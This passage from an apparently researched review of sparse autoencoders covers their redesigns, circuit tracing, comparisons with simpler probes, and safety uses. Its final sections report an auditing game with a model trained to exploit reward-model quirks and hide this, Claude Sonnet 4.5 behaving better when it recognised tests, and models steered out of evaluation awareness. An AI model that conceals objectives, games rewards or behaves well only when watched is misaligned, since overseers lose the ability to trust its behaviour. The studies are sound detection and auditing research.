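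Bussmann also led the work on Matryoshka SAEs, which, unlike these rules, were meant to prevent absorption. The SAE in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) contains a series of smaller SAEs, like the Russian dolls it is named after. The first few latents have to reconstruct the activation by themselves, then a larger group that includes them has to do the same, and so on up to the full set. If the L latent is in the first group and the lion latent isn't, the L latent has to be on for "lion", because nothing else in its group can supply that part of the activation.

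*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that Matryoshka SAEs usually do best or nearly best at removing a chosen concept from a model, and that they continue to perform well as the number of latents increases. But two training runs may still produce different sets of useful latents. Matryoshka SAEs also don't have a clear advantage on every task. In *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026), probes that could read only one latent reached about 77% accuracy with both Matryoshka and ordinary BatchTopK SAEs.

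### From latents to circuits

An SAE shows which latents are active in one layer, but finding a circuit also requires knowing how they affect the latents in the next. Cunningham and colleagues began tracing these effects in 2023. They took a latent in the last layer of Pythia-70M that predicts a closing bracket, removed the latents in the layer before it one at a time, and noted which removals weakened it. Repeating this for earlier layers produced a tree of causes, but they had to rerun the model for every latent removed.

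In March 2024, Samuel Marks, Can Rager, Eric Michaud, Yonatan Belinkov, David Bau and Aaron Mueller made the approach practical in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. They used calculus to estimate the effect of removing every latent at once, then kept only those with a large effect on the task. They also dealt with the part of the activation that an SAE fails to reconstruct. If a researcher simply replaces an activation with an edited reconstruction, any change in the model's behaviour may come from the edit or from the missing part. *Sparse Feature Circuits* treats the missing part as an extra component of the circuit and leaves it in place. If f is the original code, f′ the edited one and D the decoder, the new activation is

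x′ = x + D(f′ − f)

so with no edit the model behaves exactly as before.

The best-known experiment in the paper removes an unwanted cue from a classifier. The researchers trained the classifier on a language model's activations to tell biographies of professors from biographies of nurses. In the training data all the professors were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could succeed by detecting gender. The researchers traced which latents it relied on, read the texts that activated each one, and switched off those that seemed to be about gender. The classifier then identified professions much more accurately on a balanced set of biographies, although it had not been trained on any balanced examples. The model was small, and the researchers knew what to look for because they had planted the cue themselves. Even so, few earlier SAE papers had used the latents to fix a problem.

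The paper also brought together researchers from the two interpretability communities despite their quarrel. Bau and Belinkov had studied the internals of neural networks for years, and Belinkov had publicly complained that newcomers ignored earlier work. Marks had recently moved from mathematics, and Michaud was a student of Max Tegmark's.

Transcoders came more directly from newcomers. Jacob Dunefsky and Philippe Chlenski developed them for language model circuits with Nanda in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, published in June 2024. A transformer layer contains a block of neurons that takes in one list of numbers, x, and outputs another, y. Training one SAE on x and another on y gives two lists of latents, but the block's computation between them is still hard to interpret. A transcoder imitates the block by predicting y from x. It has the same form as an SAE, but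 the first term of its loss is the squared distance between its output and y.

Each transcoder latent has a row of encoder weights, e, which determines what it responds to, and a decoder column, d, which is what it adds to the residual stream. The direct effect of an earlier latent i on a later latent j is therefore roughly

fᵢ × (eⱼ · dᵢ)

where fᵢ is how active the earlier latent is. The part in brackets depends only on the weights, so a researcher can calculate it once and it holds for every text. If it is 0.5 and the earlier latent has a value of 3, the later one receives 1.5. With ordinary SAEs, the connection through the block changes with every input.

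A circuit traced through a transcoder describes the transcoder, which can produce the right output by a different route from the one the original neurons take. Anthropic nevertheless built its 2025 method for tracing circuits on a more elaborate type of transcoder whose latents write to several later layers. Two Anthropic fellows also used transcoders in the open-source tracing library they wrote. Anthropic's adoption of transcoders is probably the clearest case of a leading company using an idea that newcomers had brought into the field.

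Circuit experiments can also mislead researchers, whichever tool they use. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, the October 2026 survey of 138 studies, describes a case from Makelov and colleagues in which an edit changed the model's answer exactly as predicted, but through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. A successful edit therefore shows that a direction can control the behaviour, but not that it normally does.

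### A joint list of unsolved problems

By early 2025 the newcomers and the founders were writing together about the field's weaknesses. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* has 29 authors, led by Sharkey and Bilal Chughtai. They include staff at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the professors Bau and Tegmark, Atticus Geiger, who worked on causal abstraction at Stanford, and Joseph Bloom, who had been a MATS fellow a year earlier. The paper sets out what the methods can't yet do, how they might serve practical goals, and which social and political questions the field has to face, and it reports no new experiments.

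Some of its criticisms of SAEs go back to Sharkey's own review of the interim report. He wrote that SAEs find directions that are easy to separate, which may not be the ones the network uses, and that they don't show how features interact. He also mentioned shrinkage. Within about a year, researchers had several good fixes for shrinkage and had begun serious work on interactions. But they had no agreed way to tell whether an SAE's latents were the network's own units, and changing the activation rule could not provide one.

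### What was new and what lasted

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) predate 2022, and most of their redesigns also drew on earlier work. Cunningham and colleagues trace sparse coding to the 1990s and note that Yun and colleagues had already applied it to a transformer's residual stream in 2021. The TopK design came from a 2013 paper by Makhzani and Frey. JumpReLU took its name and activation function from a 2019 paper on defending networks against attacks, and Matryoshka SAEs adapted a training method for compact representations. In 2023 and 2024, newcomers and established researchers mostly improved known techniques and showed that they worked on language models.

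The newcomers made their more original contributions once the method existed and they could examine it critically. The diagnosis of absorption was new and changed what people tried to improve. Transcoders and sparse feature circuits gave researchers new ways to connect latents. BatchTopK was a modest refinement, judging by its own evidence. The laboratories' largest contribution was scale, but they also produced original findings, such as the argument that removing superposition would not give every neuron a single meaning.

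BatchTopK has lasted surprisingly well for such a small change. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (July 2026), which studies features that stay active over long stretches of text, uses it for every SAE. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, from October, still uses BatchTopK and its Matryoshka version as baselines. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) uses BatchTopK outside language, to study a network that designs molecules. These are only examples, and nobody has counted how many current papers use each design.

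Shared code and trained SAEs may have mattered as much as any of the ideas. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), which proposed a rival to Matryoshka SAEs, used code that Bussmann and colleagues had released for its artificial-data experiments. Gao and colleagues cite two early sets of SAEs for small open models, released by the then newcomers Marks in 2023 and Bloom in 2024. DeepMind helped newcomers in turn by releasing Gemma Scope, about a month before Chanin's team published its absorption results. No training programme for beginners could have afforded to train SAEs on that scale.

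## Controlled comparisons: sparse autoencoders against simpler methods

By the end of 2024, sparse autoencoders (SAEs) could reconstruct a model's activations more accurately, and with fewer active latents, than the first versions could. Researchers still didn't know whether the latents matched the features that models use, because nobody has a list of the true features. An indirect test is to pick a task that can be scored without reference to interpretability, such as detecting harmful requests, and check whether an SAE does it better than a simpler baseline.

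In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found few controlled comparisons of sparse autoencoders with simpler methods in the literature. They listed three successes, each from a study of a single example. One was the removal of gender cues from a classifier in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. They knew of only two failures, both from autumn 2024. Chaudhary and Geiger found that sparse autoencoder latents were worse than ordinary neurons at separating facts about geography. Farrell, Lau and Conmy tried to make a model forget knowledge about biological weapons by fixing the values of related latents, but baselines worked better.

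Anthropic published its first SAE paper on 4 October 2023. Kantamneni and colleagues counted seven redesigns published between April and December 2024. The first three broad comparisons with baselines appeared between January and March 2025, 15 to 17 months after Anthropic's paper. Some of the delay is understandable because all three used Gemma Scope, which Google DeepMind released only in August 2024. However, a flaw specific to Gemma Scope could have affected all three.

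### 113 classification tasks

Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels ran their comparison in Neel Nanda's stream at MATS. Kantamneni was a newcomer, but Engels had led two 2024 papers on SAEs and language model features. They collected 113 tasks with yes-or-no answers, such as whether a headline ran on the front page, whether an athlete plays basketball, and whether one sentence follows logically from another. For each task, they ran the open model Gemma 2 9B on the texts and recorded its activation on the last token. They trained ordinary probes directly on this activation, and SAE probes on only the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples.

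The researchers expected the SAE probes to do well when data was scarce or messy, because a probe limited to a few meaningful latents has fewer ways to fit chance patterns in the training examples.

With enough SAEs to choose from, one will beat the baseline on some dataset by luck. To guard against this, the team imitated a researcher choosing among several methods. For each dataset, they picked the method that scored best on one set of held-out examples, then recorded its score on another. They did this with five ordinary methods, then repeated it with SAE probes added. If an SAE probe scores 0.91 on the first set and logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, scores 0.90, the researcher picks the SAE probe. If that probe then scores 0.87 on the second set, where logistic regression would have scored 0.89, having the SAE available has made the result worse.

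When training data was plentiful, this procedure picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average score fell slightly. SAE probes did no better on average when the team cut the training set to as few as two examples or made one of the two answers rare. When the team flipped up to half of the training labels at random and compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression, the SAE probe showed no meaningful advantage.

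SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression when the test texts differed in kind from the training texts. In one task, which was to recognise sentences containing the phrase "living room", a single latent had an AUC of 0.99 on English text. (AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) On French translations its AUC fell to 0.64, because the latent didn't respond to the French phrase. Someone reading the English texts that activate the latent would have no reason to suspect this.

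Anthropic had reported a slight advantage for SAE probes in October 2024, and Kantamneni and colleagues tried to work out why. Their own SAE probes beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets when both used only the last token. Anthropic had instead used each latent's highest value anywhere in the text. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same but kept the baselines on the last token, the SAE probes won on 19.6% of datasets. That share fell to 8.7% once they added a baseline that learned which tokens to attend to. Anthropic had also used a single dataset, which may have been one of the few that suit SAEs.

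In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, Kantamneni and Engels recalled that SAE results had repeatedly looked promising until they tried hard to find a strong baseline, and then the advantage disappeared. They had wanted SAEs to outperform the baselines. They described their new results as substantially more negative than those in their earlier post.

The study also compared eight SAE designs, from the original to Matryoshka. The newer ones performed slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. Over a year of redesigns, researchers had lowered the reconstruction error without making the latents clearly more useful for this task.

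Kantamneni and colleagues presented the work at ICML in 2025. They repeated the main experiments on Llama 3.1 8B with SAEs from a different source, which makes a fault in Gemma Scope a less likely explanation for their results. They called their study a single data point and noted that even a perfect list of features might help a probe only a little.

### Harmful requests at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had put more work into sparse autoencoders (SAEs) than almost anyone. In an earlier progress report, it had named scaling SAEs to larger models and doing basic research on them as its two main goals. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on the team published a test of whether this work was producing useful results.

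They trained probes to detect whether a user was asking for something harmful. The task was hard because many prompts included a jailbreak (text meant to trick the model into complying) and others only looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous instruction. The team trained the probes on about 4,000 prompts and ran the final test on 3,850 others, which used different jailbreaks and different ways of making a harmless request look harmful.

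An ordinary linear probe reached an AUC of 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. The best single SAE latent couldn't fit the training examples. A probe with about 20 latents fitted them well but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar prompts, where the team had expected SAEs to do better. Training the SAEs further on conversations closed only about half of the gap.

The team also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the real activation. This probe scored about 0.05 lower on the unfamiliar prompts, so the SAE was discarding some information the probe needed.

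The baseline already scored 0.999 on this test, which left SAEs almost no room to beat it. Smith and colleagues would still have been encouraged if the SAEs had come close, but they didn't. The team offered several explanations. Harmful intent may be a mixture of many concepts, with no latent of its own even in a perfect SAE. The SAEs may have missed some of the relevant directions. Or the latents may represent misleading cues as clearly as the real signal, so that choosing a few latents doesn't protect against those cues. The team suspected a combination and said they were more confused than before about whether even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe on this task.

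Smith and colleagues gave basic SAE research a lower priority as a result. They said that their own experiment alone would not have justified this, but that several other groups had found similar failures at about the same time, and that the few successes mostly involved narrow or artificial tasks. They speculated that the field had over-invested in SAEs, but still thought the method useful for exploring puzzling behaviour and wanted others to study its limits. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team has also moved away from breaking models down completely and towards nearer-term safety work.

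### Steering and concept detection

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), the widest comparison, came from the Stanford group that works on causal abstraction. It tested about a dozen methods on 500 concepts, using two sizes of Gemma 2. Zhengxuan Wu had published with Atticus Geiger in 2022, so this test came from established researchers rather than newcomers.

The team took the concepts from Neuronpedia's descriptions of Gemma Scope latents, so every concept had a latent that supposedly matched it. Each concept had 144 training examples. The model to be steered wrote half of them, with no instructions about the concept, and another language model wrote the other half, which expressed the concept. In the detection test, each method classified new texts by whether they contained the concept. Some of these texts used a related word in a different sense.

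In the steering test, each method had to make the model bring the concept into its answers to ordinary instructions. An AI judge gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

An answer with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5 overall, and a zero on any measure makes the overall score zero. This matters because strong steering can easily produce nonsensical text that constantly mentions the concept.

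| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, latent chosen with labels | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |

For steering, prompting means asking the model to include the concept. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights. Difference in means subtracts one average activation from another, as in Nanda's exercise with happy and sad prompts, and the resulting direction can be used for both detection and steering. ReFT-r1, which trains one direction for both tasks together, is Wu and colleagues' own method, so they had some interest in showing that existing methods were weak.

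SAEs did badly at detection mostly because the latent whose description matched the concept was often not the one that detected it best. When the team used the labelled examples to pick a latent, the score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914. Automatic descriptions are known to be unreliable. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that identified Italian subjects with an AUC of 0.989, although its description was about the names of researchers and scientific authors.

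Latents chosen because they detected a concept well were no better than the original latents at steering the model to produce it. SAEs steered better than linear probes, even though the probes were among the best detectors, so the best direction for detecting a concept is not necessarily the best for producing it. Steering with difference in means beat the SAE on 58.7% of concepts, counting ties as half a win, and prompting beat it on 94.5%.

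### Choosing latents by their effect

One reply to AxBench was that researchers were choosing latents by what activates them when they should have chosen them by their effect on the output. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov argued in 2025 that SAEs steer well if researchers select the right latents, and proposed an "output score" for finding them. Judging by its title, a May 2026 note from Anthropic has a related finding, that a latent's connections to later parts of the model predict whether it will steer behaviour.

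In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used the output score in what they called a partial rebuttal of AxBench. They ran Gemma 2 9B on posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". They looked for latents that were active on much of the text in posts with a given tag but seldom elsewhere, discarded those with low output scores, and kept the 50 best matches for each forum. On several forums, steering with these latents worked about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though prompting still did better.

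The comparison with LoRA is less favourable to SAEs than it looks. Jørgensen and Hansen compared SAE scores on simple topics with the LoRA score from AxBench, where the concepts came from automatic descriptions that were often obscure. Prompting did better on the simple topics than it had in AxBench, which suggests that they were easier. Keeping only the best 50 matches also favoured the SAEs, because the concept a user wants to steer towards may have no good latent.

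Some of Jørgensen and Hansen's stronger evidence uses only the judge's rating for including the concept. On that measure the latents came close to prompting, so the labels mostly described what the latents caused. Leaving out the output score lowered performance only modestly, so careful labelling seems to account for most of the result. Jørgensen and Hansen nevertheless described steering with latents as "controlled damage" to the model, which makes it more suitable for research than for products.

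### Finding what nobody was looking for

A more basic objection is that these tests all begin with a known concept, whereas SAEs are supposed to help people who don't yet know what to look for. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, the October 2026 survey, cites Peng and colleagues (2025) for the view that a reusable set of latents can still support this kind of exploration.

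Even the negative studies contain some evidence for this. Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. Only the harmless dataset contained questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting punctuation. They cleaned the data, which also helped the linear probe that later beat the SAEs. They weren't sure they would have noticed the problem with linear probes alone.

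Kantamneni and Engels made two similar discoveries. In a dataset for telling human writing from ChatGPT's, one latent worked well because it responded to full stops, and the AI texts were more likely to end with one. In CoLA, a standard dataset of sentences labelled by people as grammatical or not, a latent for ungrammatical text often conflicted with the labels. Many of the labels turned out to be wrong, and a majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of them. On the mislabelled sentences, the latent gave the corrected answer considerably more often than logistic regression, which had been trained on the faulty labels.

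They then showed that logistic regression could have exposed both faults. For the full stops, they ran the trained classifier over 2.8 million tokens of general text and found that it responded most strongly to punctuation. This is a fair baseline, but the researchers already knew what they hoped to find, and confirming a discovery with a second tool is easier than making it. A fair test would give two groups the same unfamiliar dataset, provide only one group with an SAE, and count what each found. None of these studies did that, so the controlled evidence is weakest for the use where SAEs have the best case.

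### Whether the latents belong to the model

Latents that do poorly on known tasks might still be the units the model actually uses, which would make them scientifically interesting. Several groups have tested more directly whether they are.

Training an SAE starts from random weights determined by a number called the seed. If the latents were the model's own units, two SAEs trained on the same activations with different seeds should find the same latents. Paulo and Belrose (2026) found that they learn different features. A latent that appears in only one run could still describe something real, but neither run can be the complete list that safety researchers had hoped for. Agreement between runs doesn't prove that a latent is meaningful either, as the October 2026 survey points out, because two runs can share the same mistake.

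Changing an SAE's size also changes its latents, as when Anthropic's base64 latent split. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) explains why this is hard to avoid. An SAE with fewer latents than the model has concepts must either miss some concepts or combine them. One with more must leave some latents unused or have several for the same concept. Choosing the right size would require knowing how many concepts there are and how finely to divide them.

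SAEs trained on models with random weights, which have learned nothing, gave a more worrying result. The survey describes a comparison in which these SAEs and SAEs trained on normal language models had similar average interpretability scores in several of the settings tested. This can happen because text has a great deal of structure before any model processes it. Even a random network gives the word "Paris" a consistent effect on its activations, so a latent can respond to "Paris" and get a good score. Researchers had often relied on high average scores, but such scores can't show that an SAE has found anything the model learned. The result doesn't make latents from trained models meaningless, however.

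Artificial data avoids the problem because the researcher knows the right answer. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) reported that SAEs recovered only 9% of the true features in artificial data. Conjecture's team had recovered nearly all of the true features in its own test in 2022. The results depend on the setup. In an experiment by Chen and colleagues that the survey summarises, a TopK SAE recovered 98.4% of 128 true features when it could use 20 latents per input, but only 23.4% when it could use 50. Nobody knows which artificial setup most resembles a language model, so neither the 9% nor Conjecture's result is a reliable estimate of the share of features SAEs recover in real models.

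Even a latent with a clear meaning may miss many of the texts it should activate on. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) collected texts that activated a latent, asked a language model to write ten similar ones, and counted how many of the new texts activated it. Of 1,347 latents with high interpretability scores in a Gemma Scope SAE, 82 activated on at most half of the new texts, and 23 of those on at most a fifth. Human raters couldn't distinguish 79% of the missed texts from the originals, close to the 83% for real examples.

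Six per cent is a small share of latents, but the team had already excluded about four-fifths of its sample, including rare latents and those that failed on shortened versions of their own examples. The average also got worse as SAEs got wider. The first author was at a secondary school in California, and the paper appeared at the field's workshop at NeurIPS 2025. A beginner could evidently help evaluate the method as well as design it.

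By 2025, researchers were measuring more things because they lacked a gold standard. SAEBench, a benchmark by Karvonen and colleagues, combines eight measures covering reconstruction, concept detection, interpretability and how well an SAE separates one concept from another. It is useful for comparing SAEs, but the measures can rank them differently. Tian and colleagues cite SAEBench for the finding that wider SAEs reconstruct better and have more interpretable latents, but in their own test wider SAEs responded less reliably.

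Zhang and Wang complain that researchers kept adding measures without saying what a good set of latents is for. They also found that the latents that contributed most to the total activation were systematically harder to interpret and more likely to duplicate one another, a serious problem that most scores obscure because they count every latent equally. Across the SAEs they studied, which had thousands of latents each, the ten most frequently active latents typically supplied 7.8% of the total activation on an input, and in some SAEs more than 30%. Smith and colleagues had already recommended weighting latents by how often they are active. Someone tracing a circuit will encounter the dominant latents constantly, so their quality matters more than that of thousands of interpretable latents that rarely activate.

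For a known concept, the survey recommends starting with a well-tuned probe. For steering, it recommends trying directions taken straight from activations before training an SAE. In one of its examples, a test of making a model answer in a chosen language, a difference in means scored 84.5 on the raw activations and 42.3 on SAE latents, although the two methods used different layers. On this view, an SAE is worth training mainly when someone wants a detailed set of features to explore or to reuse across many questions.

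### Neurons as a baseline

SAEs seemed necessary because individual neurons seemed uninterpretable, but the evidence for this was never entirely one-sided. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, May 2023) reported clear examples both of neurons that represent one concept and of superposition. That October, Anthropic's first SAE paper stated that the neuron was not a natural unit for human understanding, and most researchers stopped treating neurons as a serious alternative to SAEs.

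Arora, Wu and colleagues, two of whom had led AxBench, returned to neurons in January 2026. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, they reported that neurons gave descriptions of a model's computation as sparse as those from SAEs, and they traced circuits through neurons directly.

In October, Nick Cammarata made a much stronger claim in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, estimating that about 90% of "neuron poles" in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job. A pole is either the positive or the negative side of a neuron's activation. Neurons in many current models can take both signs and may do something different for each. About 7% of poles had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. In 2023, a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

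Cammarata worked with Chris Olah on the 2020 paper that made polysemantic neurons famous, so this was partly a retraction. That paper showed a car feature that seemed to spread into several unrelated dog neurons, as if the network were storing it there for later use. Cammarata now says that nothing later in the network reads the car feature back out of those neurons, and knows of no second published circuit of the same kind. On this account, faults in InceptionV1's architecture made its late layers messy. In a version with newer architectural features but the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret.

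Cammarata argues that most of the remaining mixtures come from ordinary growth. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would think the neuron detected two unrelated things.

The 90% figure is a preliminary estimate. Cammarata acknowledges that it depends on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation must be for the researcher to ignore it. Cammarata also works for Goodfire, which sells interpretability research. In November, Goodfire followed with a technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which describes neurons as sparse, easy to describe and predictable. Its main test of sparsity kept the 7.8% of neurons most active on each token and set the rest to zero, which raised the model's loss by only 2.9%.

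That figure came from one model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needed to stay within the same rise in loss. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, falling from 37.9% to 21.5% in the Gemma 3 family. But the largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest, so a person would have to read far more to follow its computation. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) adds that outsiders can't tell whether the results hold for commercial models with unpublished architectures.

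Research at Anthropic by Shone and Dunlap (2026) supports part of the case. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* examines what each neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B makes the model more likely to write "John" in response to both a question about a password-cracking program (John the Ripper) and one about the Gospels (John, the author of the fourth). Judged only by what activates it, the neuron would seem to represent two unrelated concepts. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is a narrower claim than Cammarata's, because a neuron could still contribute different concepts on different occasions.

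*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) tested neurons on practical tasks. Neurons chosen without labelled examples generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labels. They steered models about as well as trained methods did. Jasmine Shone, the first author, did the work in Anthropic's fellows programme, so a junior researcher also led one of the main tests of neurons as an alternative to SAEs. As with SAEs, a supervised classifier still tends to detect a known concept better. Unlike SAE features, though, neurons are already part of the model, so they require no separate training run, don't change with an SAE's seed, and leave no part of the activation unreconstructed.

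These findings cast doubt on superposition as the explanation for why neurons looked so messy, but they don't disprove superposition itself. Each neuron adds its own fixed direction to the residual stream, and large models have many more neurons than the stream has dimensions. If most neurons do represent a concept of their own, the stream has to carry more directions than can be at right angles to one another, so some must overlap. This overlap is superposition as Anthropic defined it in 2022. A researcher who wants to read the residual stream therefore still has to separate overlapping directions, but neurons may be a better source of those directions than an SAE.

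These results are uncomfortable for three years of work on SAEs, but they don't invalidate it. Researchers in 2023 had reasonable grounds to give up on neurons, because they had examined them in small or old models and lacked today's tools for describing them. It is harder to excuse how few people went back to check. Neurons were available in every open model, and Chaudhary and Geiger had already found in 2024 that they worked better than SAE latents on one task. At the time, other researchers were publishing a new SAE design nearly every month.

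## Uses in safety work, science and business

Most of the founders of mechanistic interpretability, and many of the newcomers, wanted to make AI safer. But what people chose to study, and who has used the results, is better evidence of the direction the work took than their motives are. A researcher who worries about AI can spend two years on how models conjugate verbs, and a company that mainly wants customers can build a tool that detects a dangerous model.

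### What 75 posters were about

The New England workshop (NEMI) of August 2025 is a convenient sample because its organizers published the title of every poster. The table puts each title in the first category that fits, starting from the top.

| Category | Rule | Posters | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety problem | The title mentions an attack, a backdoor, misalignment or keeping a model safe | 4 | 5% |
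| Other application | The title mentions a practical use or a subject outside AI research, such as translation or biology | 7 | 9% |
| Method | The title is mainly about a tool, technique or benchmark | 26 | 35% |
| General understanding | Everything else, mostly how a model does something | 38 | 51% |

The four safety posters were about monitoring reasoning models for misalignment, detecting backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour), restricting a model safely to its intended purpose, and attacking image-reading models with altered pictures. Many posters in the largest group were about how models do ordinary things, such as mental arithmetic or rhyming.

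Some safety work isn't apparent from a paper's title. *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* counts as a methods paper here, but one of its main tests was a safety problem. Models fine-tuned on insecure code can start giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. Helena Casademunt and her colleagues removed the directions for unwanted concepts from the models' activations during fine-tuning, which made such answers about a tenth as common.

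Three other borderline titles concern truth in language models, comparisons of facts and moral values, and how confident an agent should be when it uses tools. Moving all four into the safety group would double it to eight posters, or 11%. Another reader would probably also move several posters between method and general understanding, but few plausible readings of the titles would make safety a large category.

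A small safety category doesn't prove that the field drifted away from safety. *Toy Models of Superposition* and *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* would both count as general understanding, although Anthropic's researchers wrote them with safety in mind, planning to understand models first and use that understanding later. Showing drift would require sorting the papers of 2022 by the same rule, and nobody has published such a comparison. But the count means that most of the work presented in Boston will help with safety only if someone later applies it.

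BlackboxNLP, the older community's workshop, seems to have a similar mix. Its *Accepted Papers* lists 28 full papers for 2025, including ones on Chinese grammar, arithmetic and prepositional phrases. At least two address a security problem. One shows that a backdoor planted in a model through one language can also work in others. Another, PrivacyScalpel, uses a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to stop models from revealing personal information. The researchers fine-tuned two open models on the Enron emails, a public archive of company correspondence, then found and suppressed the latents that carried private details. The share of email addresses that leaked fell from 5.15% to zero, and the models kept over 99% of their usefulness on other tasks.

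Events with a practical theme attract more safety work. At the Workshop on Actionable Interpretability (2025), for example, Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim presented a benchmark for probes that detect deception. Because the share of safety work varies by event, a single regional workshop is not enough to estimate it for the whole field.

MATS, the AI safety fellowship, has the opposite problem as a sample, because everyone there is supposed to be working on safety. In summer 2023 each fellow had to write a plan that named a risk from AI, explained how the project would reduce it and set out the steps. About a fifth of that cohort's final projects involved mechanistic interpretability. In winter 2023–24, interpretability featured in 52% of final presentations, but that figure covers every kind of interpretability, so the mechanistic share may not have more than doubled.

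MATS thought the winter share was too high and planned to put less emphasis on interpretability. By summer 2024, it had at least four mentors in AI governance, and fellows were also working on evaluations and on ways for people to supervise capable models. A written plan shows that fellows could connect their projects to a risk, but not that the connection was sound. The summer 2023 fellows rated their own improvement at 7.2 out of 10 for technical skills and 5.9 for explaining how research would reduce risk.

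### Finding a planted objective

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, a March 2025 paper led by Samuel Marks and Johannes Treutlein at Anthropic, reports one of the most direct tests of whether the field's tools can expose a dangerous model. Marks was a newcomer to the field who had led *Sparse Feature Circuits* a year earlier.

The organisers first had to build a model with a hidden behaviour. They wrote documents describing 52 invented quirks of reward models, the automatic graders that score a language model's answers during training. One quirk was that reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, even where it doesn't belong. Training on these documents taught the model the supposed quirks. The organisers then trained it to exploit most of them and not to reveal this when asked.

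The second stage left out a few quirks, and the model exploited those too. This suggests it had learned a general aim of doing whatever it believed graders would reward, rather than just a list of odd habits.

Four teams then had three days to find out what was wrong with the model, without knowing how the organisers had trained it. The three teams that could read the model's activations and search its training data found the hidden objective. The fourth could only send prompts and read the model's answers, and it failed.

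The successful teams' tools included SAEs, searches of the training data, and prompts designed to make the model reveal itself. With an SAE, an investigator can start from a strange answer, list the latents that were active while the model wrote it, and look at what else activates them. If a latent that is active when the model adds unwanted chocolate to a recipe also activates on documents about the preferences of reward models, the investigator has a lead that she could hardly have got from the recipe alone.

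The result is encouraging because nobody told the teams what to look for, unlike in the controlled comparisons. But the game doesn't show how much the SAEs helped, because no team had the same access to the weights and data without an SAE, and the three winning teams also differed in skill and luck. The fourth team's failure is better evidence for giving auditors this access than for using any particular tool.

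The planted objective was also easier to find than a natural one would be. The training data contained documents that openly described the quirks, so a good text search could reveal the whole objective. If a model developed an unwanted aim by accident, its training data would probably contain no such documents.

### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and test awareness

Examining a model's internals is useful to safety teams when the model may be behaving well only because it can tell it is being tested. By 2025 this had become a common problem for companies that test models.

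Anthropic used interpretability in its safety tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which it described in the model's system card in September 2025. Researchers ran snapshots from early and late in training through the same test scenarios and used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to see which latents had become more active. Several of the latents that had grown most were related to fake or suspicious situations and to safety testing. When the researchers steered the model away from these representations during the tests, it behaved worse in some cases.

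Part of the model's good behaviour in those tests seems to have depended on recognising that it was being tested. An examiner who only reads answers would struggle to show this, because she can't stop the model from noticing the test. The experiment also used SAEs for exploration, the use with the strongest case behind it. The experiment's weakness is that steering can disturb a model in other ways, so some of the extra bad behaviour may have come from general damage, even though the directions were chosen for their meaning.

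Hua, Qin, Marks and Nanda tested the idea more cleanly a month later in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed* (2025). They trained a model to add optional labels called type hints to its Python code when it classified its situation as a test, but not when it classified it as work for real users. They also trained it to treat a certain cue as a sure sign of a test. Adding a steering direction made the model write code as it would for real users, even when the cue was present.

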